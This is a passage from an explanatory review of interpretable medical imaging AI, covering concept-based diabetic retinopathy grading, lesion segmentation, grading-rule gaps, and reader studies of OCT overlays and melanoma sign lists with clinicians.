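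A correction can then make the grade less accurate. If the model has overlooked a single small haemorrhage in an eye with moderate disease, replacing the haemorrhage score with the 99th percentile puts that eye among those with the most obvious haemorrhages, and the grade may jump to severe. This is only a guess, because Storås and Sundgaard did not measure leakage, but it fits one of their results. When they corrected signs one after another across the whole test set, correcting haemorrhages brought no further improvement, and the number of haemorrhages matters more for the severe grade than the number of any other sign.

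The hidden information in this example is relevant to the diagnosis, but the same decimals could also reflect the make of camera, if a hospital with sicker patients used a particular make. A developer can check for leakage by rounding every sign score to 0 or 1 before computing the grade. If accuracy falls, the grade depended on more than which signs were present.

Training the two parts separately removes one cause of leakage, because the network is not trained to improve the grade while it learns the signs. Storås and Sundgaard trained them separately, but they started from a network that had already learned to grade, so the sign scores may still have contained some information about the grade.

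The list of signs can also be too short. With the signs corrected in all the misgraded photographs, about 35 out of 100 grades were still wrong. Some of these errors may come from wrong reference grades or a crude grading model, but six yes-or-no answers cannot express the international scale, because they record no counts and leave out venous beading and bleeding in front of the retina. The effect of missing signs is clearest in the four-sign model, which had more training photographs and detected the common signs better than the six-sign model but graded less accurately on FGADR.

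These two problems make each other worse. When the listed signs are not enough to determine the grade, training a model to get the grade right tends to push the missing information into the scores.

### Linking the signs and doing without annotators

Xu, Luo and colleagues, in *Vision-Language Models Guided Graph Concept Reasoning for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, try to recover the lost accuracy and avoid the cost of labelling. Their model represents each sign by two lists of numbers, one for its presence and one for its absence, and mixes them according to the probability α that the sign is present:

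z = α × z⁺ + (1 − α) × z⁻

The model first passes information between the signs through a graph, in which each link's strength depends on how often two signs occur together at a given grade. For example, microaneurysms and haemorrhages often appear together in moderate DR but not in mild DR. Because the model needs a grade to choose the links, a side branch predicts a preliminary grade directly from the photograph. The model then computes the final grade from the mixed lists for all the signs.

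When every training photograph had sign labels, the model's accuracy was 83.1% on the DDR collection from China and 75.5% on MFIDDR. The table also includes a plain bottleneck model and a network that predicts signs and grades side by side.

| Model | DDR | MFIDDR |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side network | 81.3% | 73.7% |
| Plain bottleneck | 80.8% | 73.0% |
| Linked signs | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| Linked signs, no human sign labels | 81.8% | 74.3% |

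The plain bottleneck lowered accuracy by less than one point here, because both kinds of model had the same labelled photographs. This supports the view that the much larger drop in accuracy in the earlier study came mainly from a shortage of labels. But the labels took a great deal of work, because ophthalmologists had to mark the signs present in each of 25,848 MFIDDR photographs.

For the last row of the table, two vision-language models and a lesion segmentation program supplied the sign labels. Grading accuracy fell slightly. Sign detection declined more, with the area under the curve (AUC) on DDR dropping from 93.5% to 89.7%. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a photograph with the sign higher than one without it, so guessing would give 50%.

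The extra accuracy comes with a greater risk of leakage, which Xu and colleagues do not measure. Each sign now passes a whole list of numbers to the grading step instead of a single score, which leaves much more room for leakage. The preliminary grade also influences the signs before the signs determine the final grade. The vision-language models received the correct grade when they labelled the training photographs, so for a severe eye they may well have listed the signs that severe eyes usually have.

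A clinician can enter a grade and have the model revise its sign scores to match. This makes some sense, since a severe eye is more likely to contain haemorrhages, but the list is then no longer an independent check on the grade. A doctor who wrongly entered "severe" could get back a list of signs that seemed to confirm it. The list also omits IRMA, venous beading and new vessels, the signs a reader most needs when deciding whether an eye is severe or proliferative.

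### Outlining the lesions first

A more direct approach is to outline each lesion and compute the grade from the outlines. A reader can check the outlines against the photograph, and a program can count the lesions in each quadrant, as the grading scale requires. Because a written rule computes the grade from whole-number counts, there are no decimal scores that could carry other information into it.

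Quellec, Al Hajj and colleagues (2020), in *ExplAIn*, showed that a network could learn to mark lesions from grades alone, without any outlines. Their system assigns every pixel to one of six classes. One class is background, and the other five start with no meaning. The program takes the highest value in each of the five maps, multiplies it by a positive weight and adds up the results to get the probability of each level of severity:

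p = σ(Σ wₘ × max Pₘ + b)

Here Pₘ is map m, wₘ is its weight, b is a constant and σ converts the sum into a probability. During training, the program also blacks out everything the maps mark and passes the result to a second classifier. It adjusts the maps until that classifier detects no disease in the retina. A penalty on the marked area keeps the maps from covering the whole photograph.

After training, the researchers compared the maps with experts' outlines in an Indian collection. One map matched haemorrhages, another matched microaneurysms, and a third marked exudates but did not separate hard from soft ones. A fourth seemed to mark signs of advanced disease, such as new vessels, but the collection had no outlines of these signs to confirm this. The weights also made sense, as microaneurysms counted most towards any DR and the advanced signs counted most towards proliferative DR.

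ExplAIn graded about as well as the same group's earlier system, which had no such maps. Its AUC was 0.994 for moderate or worse DR, compared with the earlier system's 0.986, and 0.968 for any DR, compared with 0.970. It could be trained and validated on nearly 700,000 photographs because they needed only grades.

Quellec and colleagues think the fifth map collects false alarms, meaning spots that look unusual but are irrelevant to DR. Yet its weight for any DR is 3.0, second only to the 3.9 for microaneurysms, so the system could report DR largely because of a map that nobody can name.

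Another weakness is that the highest value in a map does not directly measure the number of lesions. Quellec and colleagues found that the network compensated by giving higher values when there were more lesions or when they were more widely spread. This is a form of concept leakage. A haemorrhage value of 0.95 may reflect how many haemorrhages there are, although a reader would naturally take it to mean that one spot is almost certainly a haemorrhage. The difference can affect the diagnosis. In an eye with values of 0.90 for microaneurysms and exudates and zero for the unnamed map and the advanced signs, raising the haemorrhage value from 0.60 to 0.95 increases the probability of severe or worse DR from 0.36 to 0.71 with the published weights.

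Later systems have mostly relied on lesion outlines drawn by experts. Few photographs have these outlines, because someone has to trace every lesion, including microaneurysms only a few pixels wide. Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, list four public collections with outlines, which contain 81, 561, 757 and 1,842 photographs. Many more photographs have grades. DDR, the collection with 757 outlined photographs, and another called APTOS together contain 15,429 graded ones. Because outlines are scarce, Pu, Beale and Meng (2025), in *Geometric Self-Supervised Learning*, set out to detect exudates and bleeding without manual annotation.

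Alghamdi and colleagues' model gives each of four lesion types its own score and map. It learns from lesion outlines where they exist and from yes-or-no labels elsewhere. It worked almost as well when only half of the training photographs had outlines, so developers may be able to avoid much of the tracing. Without any outlines, the model detected lesions only slightly less well, but its maps shifted to areas outside the lesions that still raised its scores, which means it could name the right sign based on the wrong part of the retina.

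The model detected haemorrhages with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94. For microaneurysms, the AUC was above 0.9 on three collections but only 0.58 on DDR, which is little better than guessing.

Confusing one type of red spot with another may not matter if a model only has to detect disease, but it can change the grade. Sato, Nishitsuka and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Lesion-Level Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, trained a segmentation model on photographs from a set of 1,087 that they had annotated for four lesion types. The model identified no microaneurysms correctly and labelled 92.9% of them as haemorrhages. Its output still matched the annotations on whether any lesion was present in more than 95% of photographs. But a program that applied the international scale to the model's findings would grade many eyes with mild retinopathy as moderate.

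The signs that define severe DR are also hard to outline. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Diabetic retinopathy grading with respect to the segmented lesions*, reports that its network detected venous beading, IRMA and microaneurysms less well than haemorrhages and exudates, and that this affects the grade. Good outlines do not guarantee a good grade. In *A Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for the Detection and Grading*, the AUC during development was 0.94 for outlining lesions but 0.80 for classifying DR from them, and the classification AUC fell to 0.65 on photographs from outside the development data.

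### Glaucoma, where the signs are changes of shape

Outlines are less informative in glaucoma because most of its signs are changes to structures that every eye has. The optic disc has a hollow in the middle, called the cup, with a rim of nerve tissue around it. Glaucoma thins the rim and enlarges the cup. Outlining the rim on a photograph gives the reader very little information unless the display also labels it as too thin.

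The JustRAIGS challenge of 2024 asked developers to build models that decide whether a fundus photograph calls for a glaucoma referral and justify any referral by marking ten features as present or absent. Six of the features come in pairs, one for the upper and one for the lower part of the disc or retina: a thinned rim, a defect in the nerve fibre layer, and a gap between the rim and a small vessel that normally runs along it. The other four are a large cup, a haemorrhage on the disc, vessels displaced towards the nose, and visible pores at the bottom of the cup.

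The organisers scored referral by sensitivity at 95% specificity. For the features, they used a version of the Hamming loss, which is the share of yes-or-no answers that are wrong. A poor justification can score well on this measure. If an eye has three of the ten features and a model reports none, only three of its answers are wrong and its loss is 0.3, although it has given the doctor no reason for the referral.

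The challenge scored the two tasks separately, so a developer could use one network for the referral and another for the features. High scores on both would show that the model recognised the signs, but not that it referred the patient because of them. A bottleneck model can show, at least in part, that the signs led to the referral.

### When the signs do not settle the grade

A model that named every sign correctly would still need a rule for turning the signs into a grade. In *One Scale, Four Texts*, Rovai and Rovai (2026) examined how well published rules do this. They translated four documents into logical form: the English screening definitions of 2025, an Italian guideline of 2015, the international scale as published in 2003, and the same scale as set out by the International Council of Ophthalmology (ICO) in 2017. They used a computer to check these against more than 1.4 billion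 combinations of findings. Where the wording was ambiguous, they tested every reading they thought the words could support.

Three of the documents have no category for some eyes, however their wording is interpreted. The English definitions give no retinopathy grade to an eye whose only sign is a hard exudate. In the ICO table, every non-proliferative grade above "no DR" requires microaneurysms, so an eye with only a cotton wool spot has no grade. No row of the Italian table covers an eye with only a vitreous haemorrhage.

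The invented photograph illustrates another gap in the ICO table. Its hard exudates are half a disc diameter from the fovea. An eye counts as free of macular oedema only if it has no hard exudates in the macula, but both grades of oedema require retinal thickening. If this retina is not thickened, the table gives it no macular grade. The 2003 version does not have this gap, because either thickening or hard exudates are enough for a diagnosis of oedema.

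When the written rules don't cover a case, human graders choose the nearest sensible category, often without noticing the gap. A bottleneck model also fills the gap, but less visibly. Its logistic regression always returns a grade, and in these cases the grade depends on how the training images were labelled. Rovai and Rovai also gave language models the written rules and told them to apply the text literally. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with its reasoning switched off, still assigned a category in 12 of the 13 cases where the rules had none, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported all 13 gaps.

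The documents can also give different advice for the same list of signs. For an eye with normal vision, no thickening, microaneurysms and a cotton wool spot, the ICO table recommends a referral and the English definitions recommend routine rescreening. If the same eye had only microaneurysms, but more than 20 in every quadrant, the English definitions would recommend a referral and the ICO table another check in 6 to 12 months. Changing a single threshold could not reconcile the two documents, because each is stricter in one of these cases.

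Classifiers learn these differences from their training labels. Rovai and Rovai trained one network on referral decisions that followed the English definitions and another on decisions that followed the ICO table, using the same 310 photographs. The first matched the English decisions for 92.3% of photographs but the ICO decisions for only 79.7%. A developer who pools photographs graded under different documents may therefore be training a model on several definitions of "refer".

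The researchers tested how often the documents disagree about real eyes by applying the rules to photographs with annotated lesions. In the DDR collection, the English and ICO rules both gave a clear decision on referral for 570 eyes, and they disagreed about 153 of them (26.8%). This calculation assumed that none of the retinas was thickened. Without that assumption, both rules gave a clear decision for only 147 eyes, and they agreed on all of them.

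So the disagreement depended on whether the retina was swollen, which none of the photographs could show. Even a perfect list of visible signs would not settle those referral decisions until someone examined the eye in stereo or took an OCT scan.

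## Highlighted signs that lowered accuracy: optometrists reading retinal scans

An OCT scan is similar to ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound. It can show details as small as about five thousandths of a millimetre. One common scanner produces 128 cross-sections through a block of retina 6 millimetres square.

One AI system for OCT maps the tissues and signs in a scan before giving a diagnosis. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing this map helps. Thirty optometrists agreed with the reference standard on 81% of answers without AI, 75% with the AI's diagnosis, and 68% with both the diagnosis and the map. Yet they trusted the AI more when they could see the map.

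### One network to find the signs, another to diagnose

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which the AI company DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its first network segments the scan by assigning every point to one of 15 classes. Some classes are normal tissue, some are signs of disease, such as fluid within the retina, and three are artefacts, such as the gap left by a blink. The second network receives only the resulting map. It computes a probability for each of four levels of referral urgency and each of ten diagnoses, including "normal".

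The first network learned from 877 scans in which eye specialists had traced the tissues by hand, marking only three to five slices per scan. The second network learned from 14,884 scans that the first had segmented, each paired with a diagnosis and a referral decision.

Some parts of a scan are too unclear for anyone to be sure what they show, so the developers trained five copies of each network. The five segmentation networks produce maps that differ mainly where the image is unclear. Each of the five diagnostic networks then processes each of the five maps, and the system averages the 25 results.

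In a test on 997 patients, the system gave the wrong referral advice for 5.5%. The best two of eight human experts, given only the scan, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. A single network trained to go straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so the intermediate map did not reduce accuracy.

The map also made it easier to adapt the system to another manufacturer's scanner. At first the error rate on the new scans was 46.6%. It fell to 3.4% after the developers retrained only the first of the two networks, using 152 scans from that machine.

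This design looked well suited to explanation. De Fauw and colleagues argued that it resembles the way clinicians work, because it separates identifying what the scan contains from deciding what to do about it. A doctor could check the map and dismiss the diagnosis if a poor image had spoiled the segmentation. The developers expected the map to be particularly useful in difficult and ambiguous cases. Such cases are common, and their eight experts agreed on only 63.5% of cases even with all the patient information available.

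The map is also arguably more faithful than a heatmap, because the second network has no other information about the scan. But that network is also a deep network with no readable rule. The map shows what the network received but not how it weighed each part, so a marked pocket of fluid might have decided the diagnosis or barely affected it.

### Three displays and deliberately difficult cases

The 30 optometrists all worked at Moorfields, and none had used the system before. Half had more experience in retina clinics than the rest. Each read 30 cases, choosing the most probable of ten diagnoses and one of four referral decisions. For every case they saw the patient's age, sex and visual acuity, a colour photograph of the retina, and the full OCT scan, which they could scroll through as they would at work.

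For ten cases they saw nothing more. For another ten, a bar chart also showed the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis and referral level. For the last ten, they saw the bar chart and a coloured overlay of the segmentation on every slice. The overlay averaged the five maps, which would have made it hard to see where the networks disagreed. Carmichael and colleagues based the display on a mock-up from the 2018 work, and nobody had established that it was a good way to present the results.

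The researchers deliberately chose cases that were difficult for the AI. In 20% its diagnosis disagreed with the reference standard, and in another 40% it gave a high probability to more than one diagnosis. A random sample of 30 cases might have included only one or two errors, too few to study how people respond to them. The outputs came from the AI itself, unlike the invented answers in the glaucoma experiment. The optometrists did not learn how accurate the system was until after the study.

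The table shows how many answers agreed with the reference standard, with separate columns for cases where the AI was right and wrong.

| Display | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 242 of 300 (81%) | – | – |
| AI diagnosis | 224 of 300 (75%) | 199 of 210 (95%) | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| AI diagnosis and segmentation | 204 of 300 (68%) | 174 of 210 (83%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

The AI counts as wrong in 30% of these cases, although the researchers had selected only 20% as errors. The remaining 10% were probably ambiguous cases in which the diagnosis the AI rated most likely differed from the reference standard.

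The evidence that the diagnosis alone lowered accuracy is weak. The difference from unaided reading was barely significant (p = 0.049) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out three cases of epiretinal membrane. The further fall with the segmentation is better supported (p = 0.011).

When the AI was wrong, the optometrists usually gave the same wrong answer. This was true of 58 of their 65 errors with the diagnosis alone and 53 of 60 with the segmentation. These matching errors look like over-reliance, though scans that mislead a good AI system may also mislead people. The two explanations can't be separated because nobody read those scans without the AI's diagnosis.

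The segmentation lowered accuracy when the AI was right, because it led optometrists to reject correct advice. They gave 25 fewer correct answers in those cases. When the AI was wrong, they gave five more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The usual worry is over-reliance on the AI, though the Tübingen study detected no harm from wrong predictions. Later experiments tested for over-reliance in physicians reading chest radiographs.

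Less experienced optometrists trusted the AI more than their colleagues did and were less confident in their own answers, but their accuracy was not significantly different. Neither display changed readers' confidence.

Readers reported more trust in the AI with the segmentation, even though they agreed with its diagnosis less often. Carmichael and colleagues suggest that the overlay made the system seem more transparent. Another possibility is that readers trusted the picture more than the bar chart. An optometrist who saw fluid marked on the scan and "dry macular degeneration" on the chart could believe the AI about the fluid, reject its diagnosis, and still report high trust. A clinic that asked its staff whether they liked the overlay would therefore get a misleading idea of its value.

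### A membrane too small to matter

To find out why the segmentation lowered agreement, the researchers compared matched cases across the three displays. Two sets of cases stood out.

In the first set, both the reference standard and the AI's diagnosis were "normal". Of the 30 optometrists, 28 agreed without AI and 29 agreed when they saw the AI's diagnosis. In the matched case with the segmentation, only 23 agreed. The other seven diagnosed an epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of fibrous tissue on the inner surface of the retina.

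The overlay coloured small areas of membrane dark blue. Very similar bright areas were visible in the matched scan without an overlay, but almost everyone called that eye normal. Those readers may have missed the bright areas or judged them unimportant. When the AI coloured and named such an area, seven readers gave it as their diagnosis.

The segmentation correctly marked the membrane, since the specialists who traced the training scans had followed a protocol that required them to mark any membrane, however slight. Doctors making a diagnosis normally mention a membrane only if it matters to the patient, and De Fauw and colleagues note that a small one may be a normal feature of ageing. The overlay and the diagnosis therefore used different thresholds, and nothing on the screen indicated this to the reader.

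The 2018 system calculated its score for epiretinal membrane directly from the volume of membrane in the segmentation map, so a tiny membrane would give a low score. The overlay showed where the membrane was, but not how large one has to be to count as disease.

### Fluid without leaking vessels

The second set of cases concerned age-related macular degeneration, which has a dry and a wet form. In the dry form, deposits build up under the retina and patches of tissue may waste away (atrophy). In the wet form, new blood vessels grow from the layer beneath the retina and leak. Wet disease needs urgent treatment because it can quickly cause permanent loss of sight.

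The AI's diagnosis of dry macular degeneration matched the reference standard. With each of the two displays that lacked the segmentation, 29 of the 30 optometrists made the same diagnosis. With the segmentation, 19 did, and the other 11 diagnosed the wet form, in which new vessels grow.

The overlay coloured pockets of fluid within the retina light blue, above an area of atrophy. Fluid is an important sign of leaking vessels, so the 11 readers had a reason for their answer. But Carmichael and colleagues identify these pockets as pseudocysts, small cavities that can form in wasted tissue without any leak. The scan also showed a detachment of the pigment layer beneath the retina, which can accompany new vessels. The detachments were more pronounced in the matched scan without the overlay, yet almost nobody diagnosed wet disease from it. This makes it more likely that the colouring changed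 the readers' minds, rather than a difference between the eyes.

De Fauw and colleagues had described a similar difficulty in an 84-year-old man with advanced atrophy. Their system correctly found the atrophy but suggested an urgent referral because of possible new vessels, although the reference standard was a routine referral. They presented this as an ambiguous case where seeing the segmentation might help a clinician. In the optometrists' study, the segmentation moved readers towards the more urgent diagnosis even though the AI's diagnosis was correct.

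That mistake is less dangerous than missing wet disease, which could cause a patient to lose their sight. If the 11 readers had followed the hospital's referral categories, they would have sent the patient to a specialist sooner than necessary. A clinic that often did this would fill its urgent appointments with people who didn't need them.

### From a visible sign to a diagnosis

In both cases the marked feature was visible in the scan and was included in the map given to the second network. Someone checking the overlay point by point might have approved it. Readers then mistakenly took the sign as evidence for a diagnosis that it did not justify in that eye.

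Whether a sign justifies a diagnosis can depend on its size and on what surrounds it. A membrane may need to reach a certain size before it counts as disease, and a pocket of fluid can mean something different above wasted tissue. The second network could take account of both because it processed the whole map and was trained on doctors' diagnoses. The overlay only coloured each tissue class, so readers had to judge size and surroundings themselves.

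Carmichael and colleagues conclude that displays must distinguish between what is detectable and what is clinically significant, and that any picture added to a diagnosis should be consistent with it. A developer could do this by hiding every sign below a certain size, but the display would then be less faithful, because the second network would have received marks that the reader could not see. It would also hide the evidence when the AI had wrongly dismissed a small sign. The developer could instead keep the mark and add a note, such as "trace of membrane, within the normal range for age". The study did not test either approach.

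### What counts as the right answer

The reference standard was the diagnosis an ophthalmologist made after examining the patient in person. For the two analysed cases, Carmichael and colleagues accept that even a specialist might reasonably diagnose a membrane or new vessels from the scan. For a trace of membrane, they consider both "normal" and "epiretinal membrane" acceptable. The optometrists had to choose one diagnosis, so they couldn't answer "normal, with a trace of membrane".

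If the seven membrane diagnoses and the 11 diagnoses of new vessels were counted as correct, the total with the segmentation would rise from 204 to 222. The total with the diagnosis alone would be between 224 and 226, because only one reader in each matched case had disagreed with the reference standard. Almost all of the gap between the two displays would disappear. The overlay would still have changed readers' conclusions, but it would be much harder to call the change a loss of accuracy.

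The comparison also used few cases. Every optometrist read all 30, but each case appeared in only one of the three displays, so the results depend on how well the researchers matched three sets of ten eyes. A retina specialist confirmed the matches, but no two eyes are identical, and 300 answers per display do not make up for having only ten cases. The two analysed cases account for 16 of the 20 correct answers lost when the segmentation was added.

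Readers also did better on the first ten cases than on the last ten (p = 0.041), perhaps because they grew tired. Carmichael and colleagues had divided the readers into three groups so that each display came first for one group, second for another and third for the remaining one. Tiredness alone therefore should not have made readers do worse with one display than with the others.

With only three orders, though, each display always followed the same other display unless it came first. If reading with one display affected how people approached the next, the design could not separate that effect from the effect of the display itself. Statistical tests also suggested that the effect of order differed between displays (p = 0.032).

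The optometrists took part remotely and in their own time. They needed between 16 minutes and three hours, and some were probably doing other things at the same time, so the researchers did not analyse reading speed. The study therefore can't show whether the overlay saved time, as the boxes did in the Tübingen study.

### If the AI were usually right

The AI was right in only 70% of the cases that readers saw with its diagnosis, far less often than it would be in a clinic. A simple calculation shows how the result might change with a more accurate system. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

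accuracy = p × accuracy when the AI is right + (1 − p) × accuracy when it is wrong

Accuracy here means the readers' accuracy. With the diagnosis alone, readers were correct in 199 of 210 answers when the AI was right (0.948) and 25 of 90 when it was wrong (0.278). At p = 0.70, the formula gives back the 75% in the table. At p = 0.95 it gives

0.95 × 0.948 + 0.05 × 0.278 = 0.914, or about 91%

With the segmentation, the two rates were 174 of 210 (0.829) and 30 of 90 (0.333):

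0.95 × 0.829 + 0.05 × 0.333 = 0.804, or about 80%

With a better AI system, the gap between the displays grows from about 7 points to 11, because the segmentation lowered accuracy in the cases where the AI was right, and a better system is right more often. At these rates, the segmentation would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about a third of the time.

This calculation illustrates how the mix of cases affects the result, but it does not forecast results in a clinic. The formula changes the share of correct outputs but keeps the readers' two accuracy rates fixed, and both rates come from an unusual selection of cases. Many of the correct outputs in the study were for ambiguous eyes. In a clinic, far more would be for eyes with an obvious diagnosis, where a coloured overlay would be less likely to change a reader's mind.

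The rates also come from only seven cases per display where the AI was right and three where it was wrong. Without the two analysed cases, when the AI was right, readers answered correctly 141 times out of 150 with the diagnosis alone and 132 times out of 150 with the segmentation. The formula then gives about 91% and 85%, so removing two pairs of scans halves the gap. This calculation probably makes the segmentation look better than it was, since the researchers chose those cases because they showed such a clear difference.

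Readers would probably also behave differently. After a year of finding the system nearly always right, optometrists might defer to its diagnosis or learn to ignore tiny blue patches. The 91% also can't be compared with the 81% that readers achieved without AI, because unaided readers would do better on a normal mix of cases too. The value of 0.95 is only a round number, and the 5.5% error rate from 2018 was for referral decisions, while the optometrists' scores were for diagnoses.

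### Later studies of AI help with OCT

*Impact of AI-enhanced three-dimensional OCT scans on disease activity assessment in patients* (Kortuem, Zarranz-Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tested segmentation in a larger study with a narrower question. Physicians assessed OCT scans with and without added segmentation information to judge whether wet macular degeneration was active in people already receiving injections for it. This judgement guides further treatment, and some patients receive too little.

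The segmentation made no detectable difference to the reviewers' assessments (odds ratio 1.078, p = 0.229). Agreement among reviewers was also similar. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.416 with the segmentation and 0.402 without it.

Fluid is directly relevant to this judgement, so segmentation had a better chance of helping here than in the optometrists' study. The patients had already been diagnosed with wet disease, so readers could not mistake the dry form for it, which may be why the segmentation did no measurable harm. The low agreement might mean that reviewers disagreed more about what the fluid implied than about whether it was there. If so, marking the fluid more clearly would not resolve their disagreement.

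Some of the same researchers have since studied referrals from high-street optometrists to hospitals. *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, by Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of a referral pathway and a study of diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy figures from such a setting could provide a more realistic value of p for the formula, but the readers' two accuracy rates would have to come from another reader study.

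Fong, Wong and colleagues compared retina specialists with other doctors who used an AI assistant called PathFinder to interpret OCT scans. A review, *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, reports moderate to substantial agreement between the two groups and a median time of under 20 seconds per assessment. The assisted doctors correctly ruled out disease more than 90% of the time, but how often they detected it varied between conditions. To find out whether PathFinder helped, researchers would also need to know how the same doctors read the scans without it.

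## A written list of signs for melanoma: dermatologists tested with and without it

The optometrists at Moorfields saw coloured tissues and had to judge what they meant for the diagnosis. An AI system for skin cancer names signs that dermatologists already use, outlines them on the image and derives its diagnosis from them. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested this display on 116 clinicians, almost four times as many as in the largest retinal study of displayed signs. The AI's diagnosis made the clinicians more accurate. Adding the signs raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which may be due to chance, although the clinicians became more confident and trusted the AI more. A follow-up in 2025 found a larger gain from the signs.

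Displays like this are uncommon. A systematic review, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found 26 papers on explanations for skin cancer AI. Seventeen used image-based explanations such as heatmaps, and eight used text based on concepts dermatologists know.

### Ten signs of melanoma and eight of a harmless mole

Dermatologists examine suspicious spots with a dermatoscope, a magnifying glass with a light. The system classifies photographs taken through one as either melanoma, which causes most deaths from skin cancer, or nevus, an ordinary mole.

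The list has ten signs of melanoma and eight of a nevus (mole), which the developers took from published descriptions and revised using dermatologists' comments. The melanoma signs include grey patterns, white lines, black dots near the edge, and blood vessels of several different shapes. A mole with only one pattern and one colour is probably harmless. The meaning of some signs depends on their position or extent. Finger-like projections at the edge suggest melanoma if they occupy part of the border and a nevus if they go all the way round. On the palms and soles, parallel lines suggest melanoma if they run along the ridges of the skin and a nevus if they run in the furrows.

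Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 spots, all with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. One of them went through every image. The annotators knew each diagnosis, chose the signs that explained it and outlined where those signs were. Knowing the diagnosis prevented misdiagnoses from affecting the labels, but it could also influence which signs they recorded. The list of signs for a nevus included "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. An annotator can apply that description only after deciding that the spot is harmless. One annotator used it for most of the nevi, and it became the system's most common explanation for a nevus.

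The classifier is a concept bottleneck model with an unusually simple last step. It reports melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs. The developers chose two because it gave the best balance between missed melanomas and false alarms, and an existing checklist for dermatologists works in a similar way. A dermatologist can apply this rule by hand. If the system reports grey patterns and white lines, but the dermatologist decides that the grey patterns aren't there, only one sign is left and the rule gives "nevus".

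To tie each sign to a place, the developers used the experts' outlines in training. The program draws a Grad-CAM map for each sign and adds a penalty when the map and the outline differ:

L = L_C + 10 × L_A, where L_A = 1 − average of 2AH / (A + H)

L_C is the error in naming the signs, A is the map and H is the outline. L_A falls to zero when A and H match perfectly, so the system can learn to place the map for "white lines" over the white lines. The rule connects the named signs to the diagnosis exactly, but the outline on the screen comes from Grad-CAM and is still an estimate of what the network used.

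Several checks suggest that the estimate is reasonable. The maps were on average 36 times as strong inside the spot as on the surrounding skin, compared with four times for an ordinary classifier. Rulers often lie beside a spot in these photographs and can mislead a classifier. When the developers pasted rulers into the images, the ordinary classifier's output changed more than the new system's. That comparison slightly favors the new system, because the developers averaged the changes over all the sign scores, which could hide a large change in one of them. Naming the signs did not reduce accuracy, as the system scored 81% on the test images and the ordinary classifier 80%.

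The clinician sees the diagnosis, a written list of signs and white outlines on the image. The list labels each sign "strong evidence" or "some evidence", depending on the model's confidence. Outlines appear only for signs with strong evidence. If there are none, only the most likely sign is outlined, even when the diagnosis rests on more than one. Dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected coloured heatmaps because the colours hid the spot they were trying to examine.

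### Three rounds with the same images

The readers were 82 qualified dermatologists, 33 trainees and a specialist nurse. Each had a set of 14 different spots, half of them melanomas, and one repeated image. They diagnosed the set in three rounds at least two weeks apart, first without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with both the diagnosis and the signs. Nobody told them that each round used the same images. From the second round on, they knew the system's sensitivity and specificity. The biopsies supplied the reference standard, so the right answer was less open to dispute than in the OCT study.

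The 2023 preprint *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* scores both the diagnosis and the decision whether to cut the spot out. The dermatologists could choose "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)". Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two rows in the table.

| | No help | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
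| Melanomas called melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Nevi called nevus | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas readers would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi readers would leave in | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI (1–10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |

Dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose by 6.1 points when they saw the AI's diagnosis (P < 0.0001) and by another 0.9 when they also saw the signs (P = 0.34). Adding the signs, 52 dermatologists did better, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same. As in the Google and Tübingen studies, most of the improvement came from the diagnosis.

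The decision to remove a spot matters more to the patient than its name, and the signs seem even less useful for that decision. Out of 100 melanomas, readers would have removed 74 without help and 90 with the AI's diagnosis, whether or not it came with signs. Out of 100 nevi, they would have removed 42 without help, 51 with the diagnosis, and 54 with the signs as well. Adding the signs was thus associated with about three more removals per 100 nevi and almost no additional melanomas removed. The preprint gives no significance test for these figures, and some of the nevus removals may have been sensible, since German guidelines recommend removing certain types. The four-point rise in melanomas named correctly would have changed little for patients, because readers who called those spots "nevus" had mostly decided to remove them anyway.

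The fixed order limits both comparisons. Everyone saw the signs last, so any benefit from viewing the same images a third time would look like a benefit of the signs. Everyone also saw the diagnosis after a first round without help, in which they had to select signs and draw outlines. The study had no group that repeated the images without AI.

### How large were the gains in confidence and trust?

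Chanda and colleagues report that the signs raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, both highly significant. But on the ten-point scale, mean confidence rose by only 0.26 points and mean trust by 0.24, or about 3.5% each.

The larger percentages probably come from averaging the relative change for each image, which gives low starting scores more weight. If one reader's trust in a case rises from 2 to 4 and another's falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though mean trust is unchanged. The increases are real but modest, and confidence had already risen by 0.86 points when readers first saw the AI's diagnosis.

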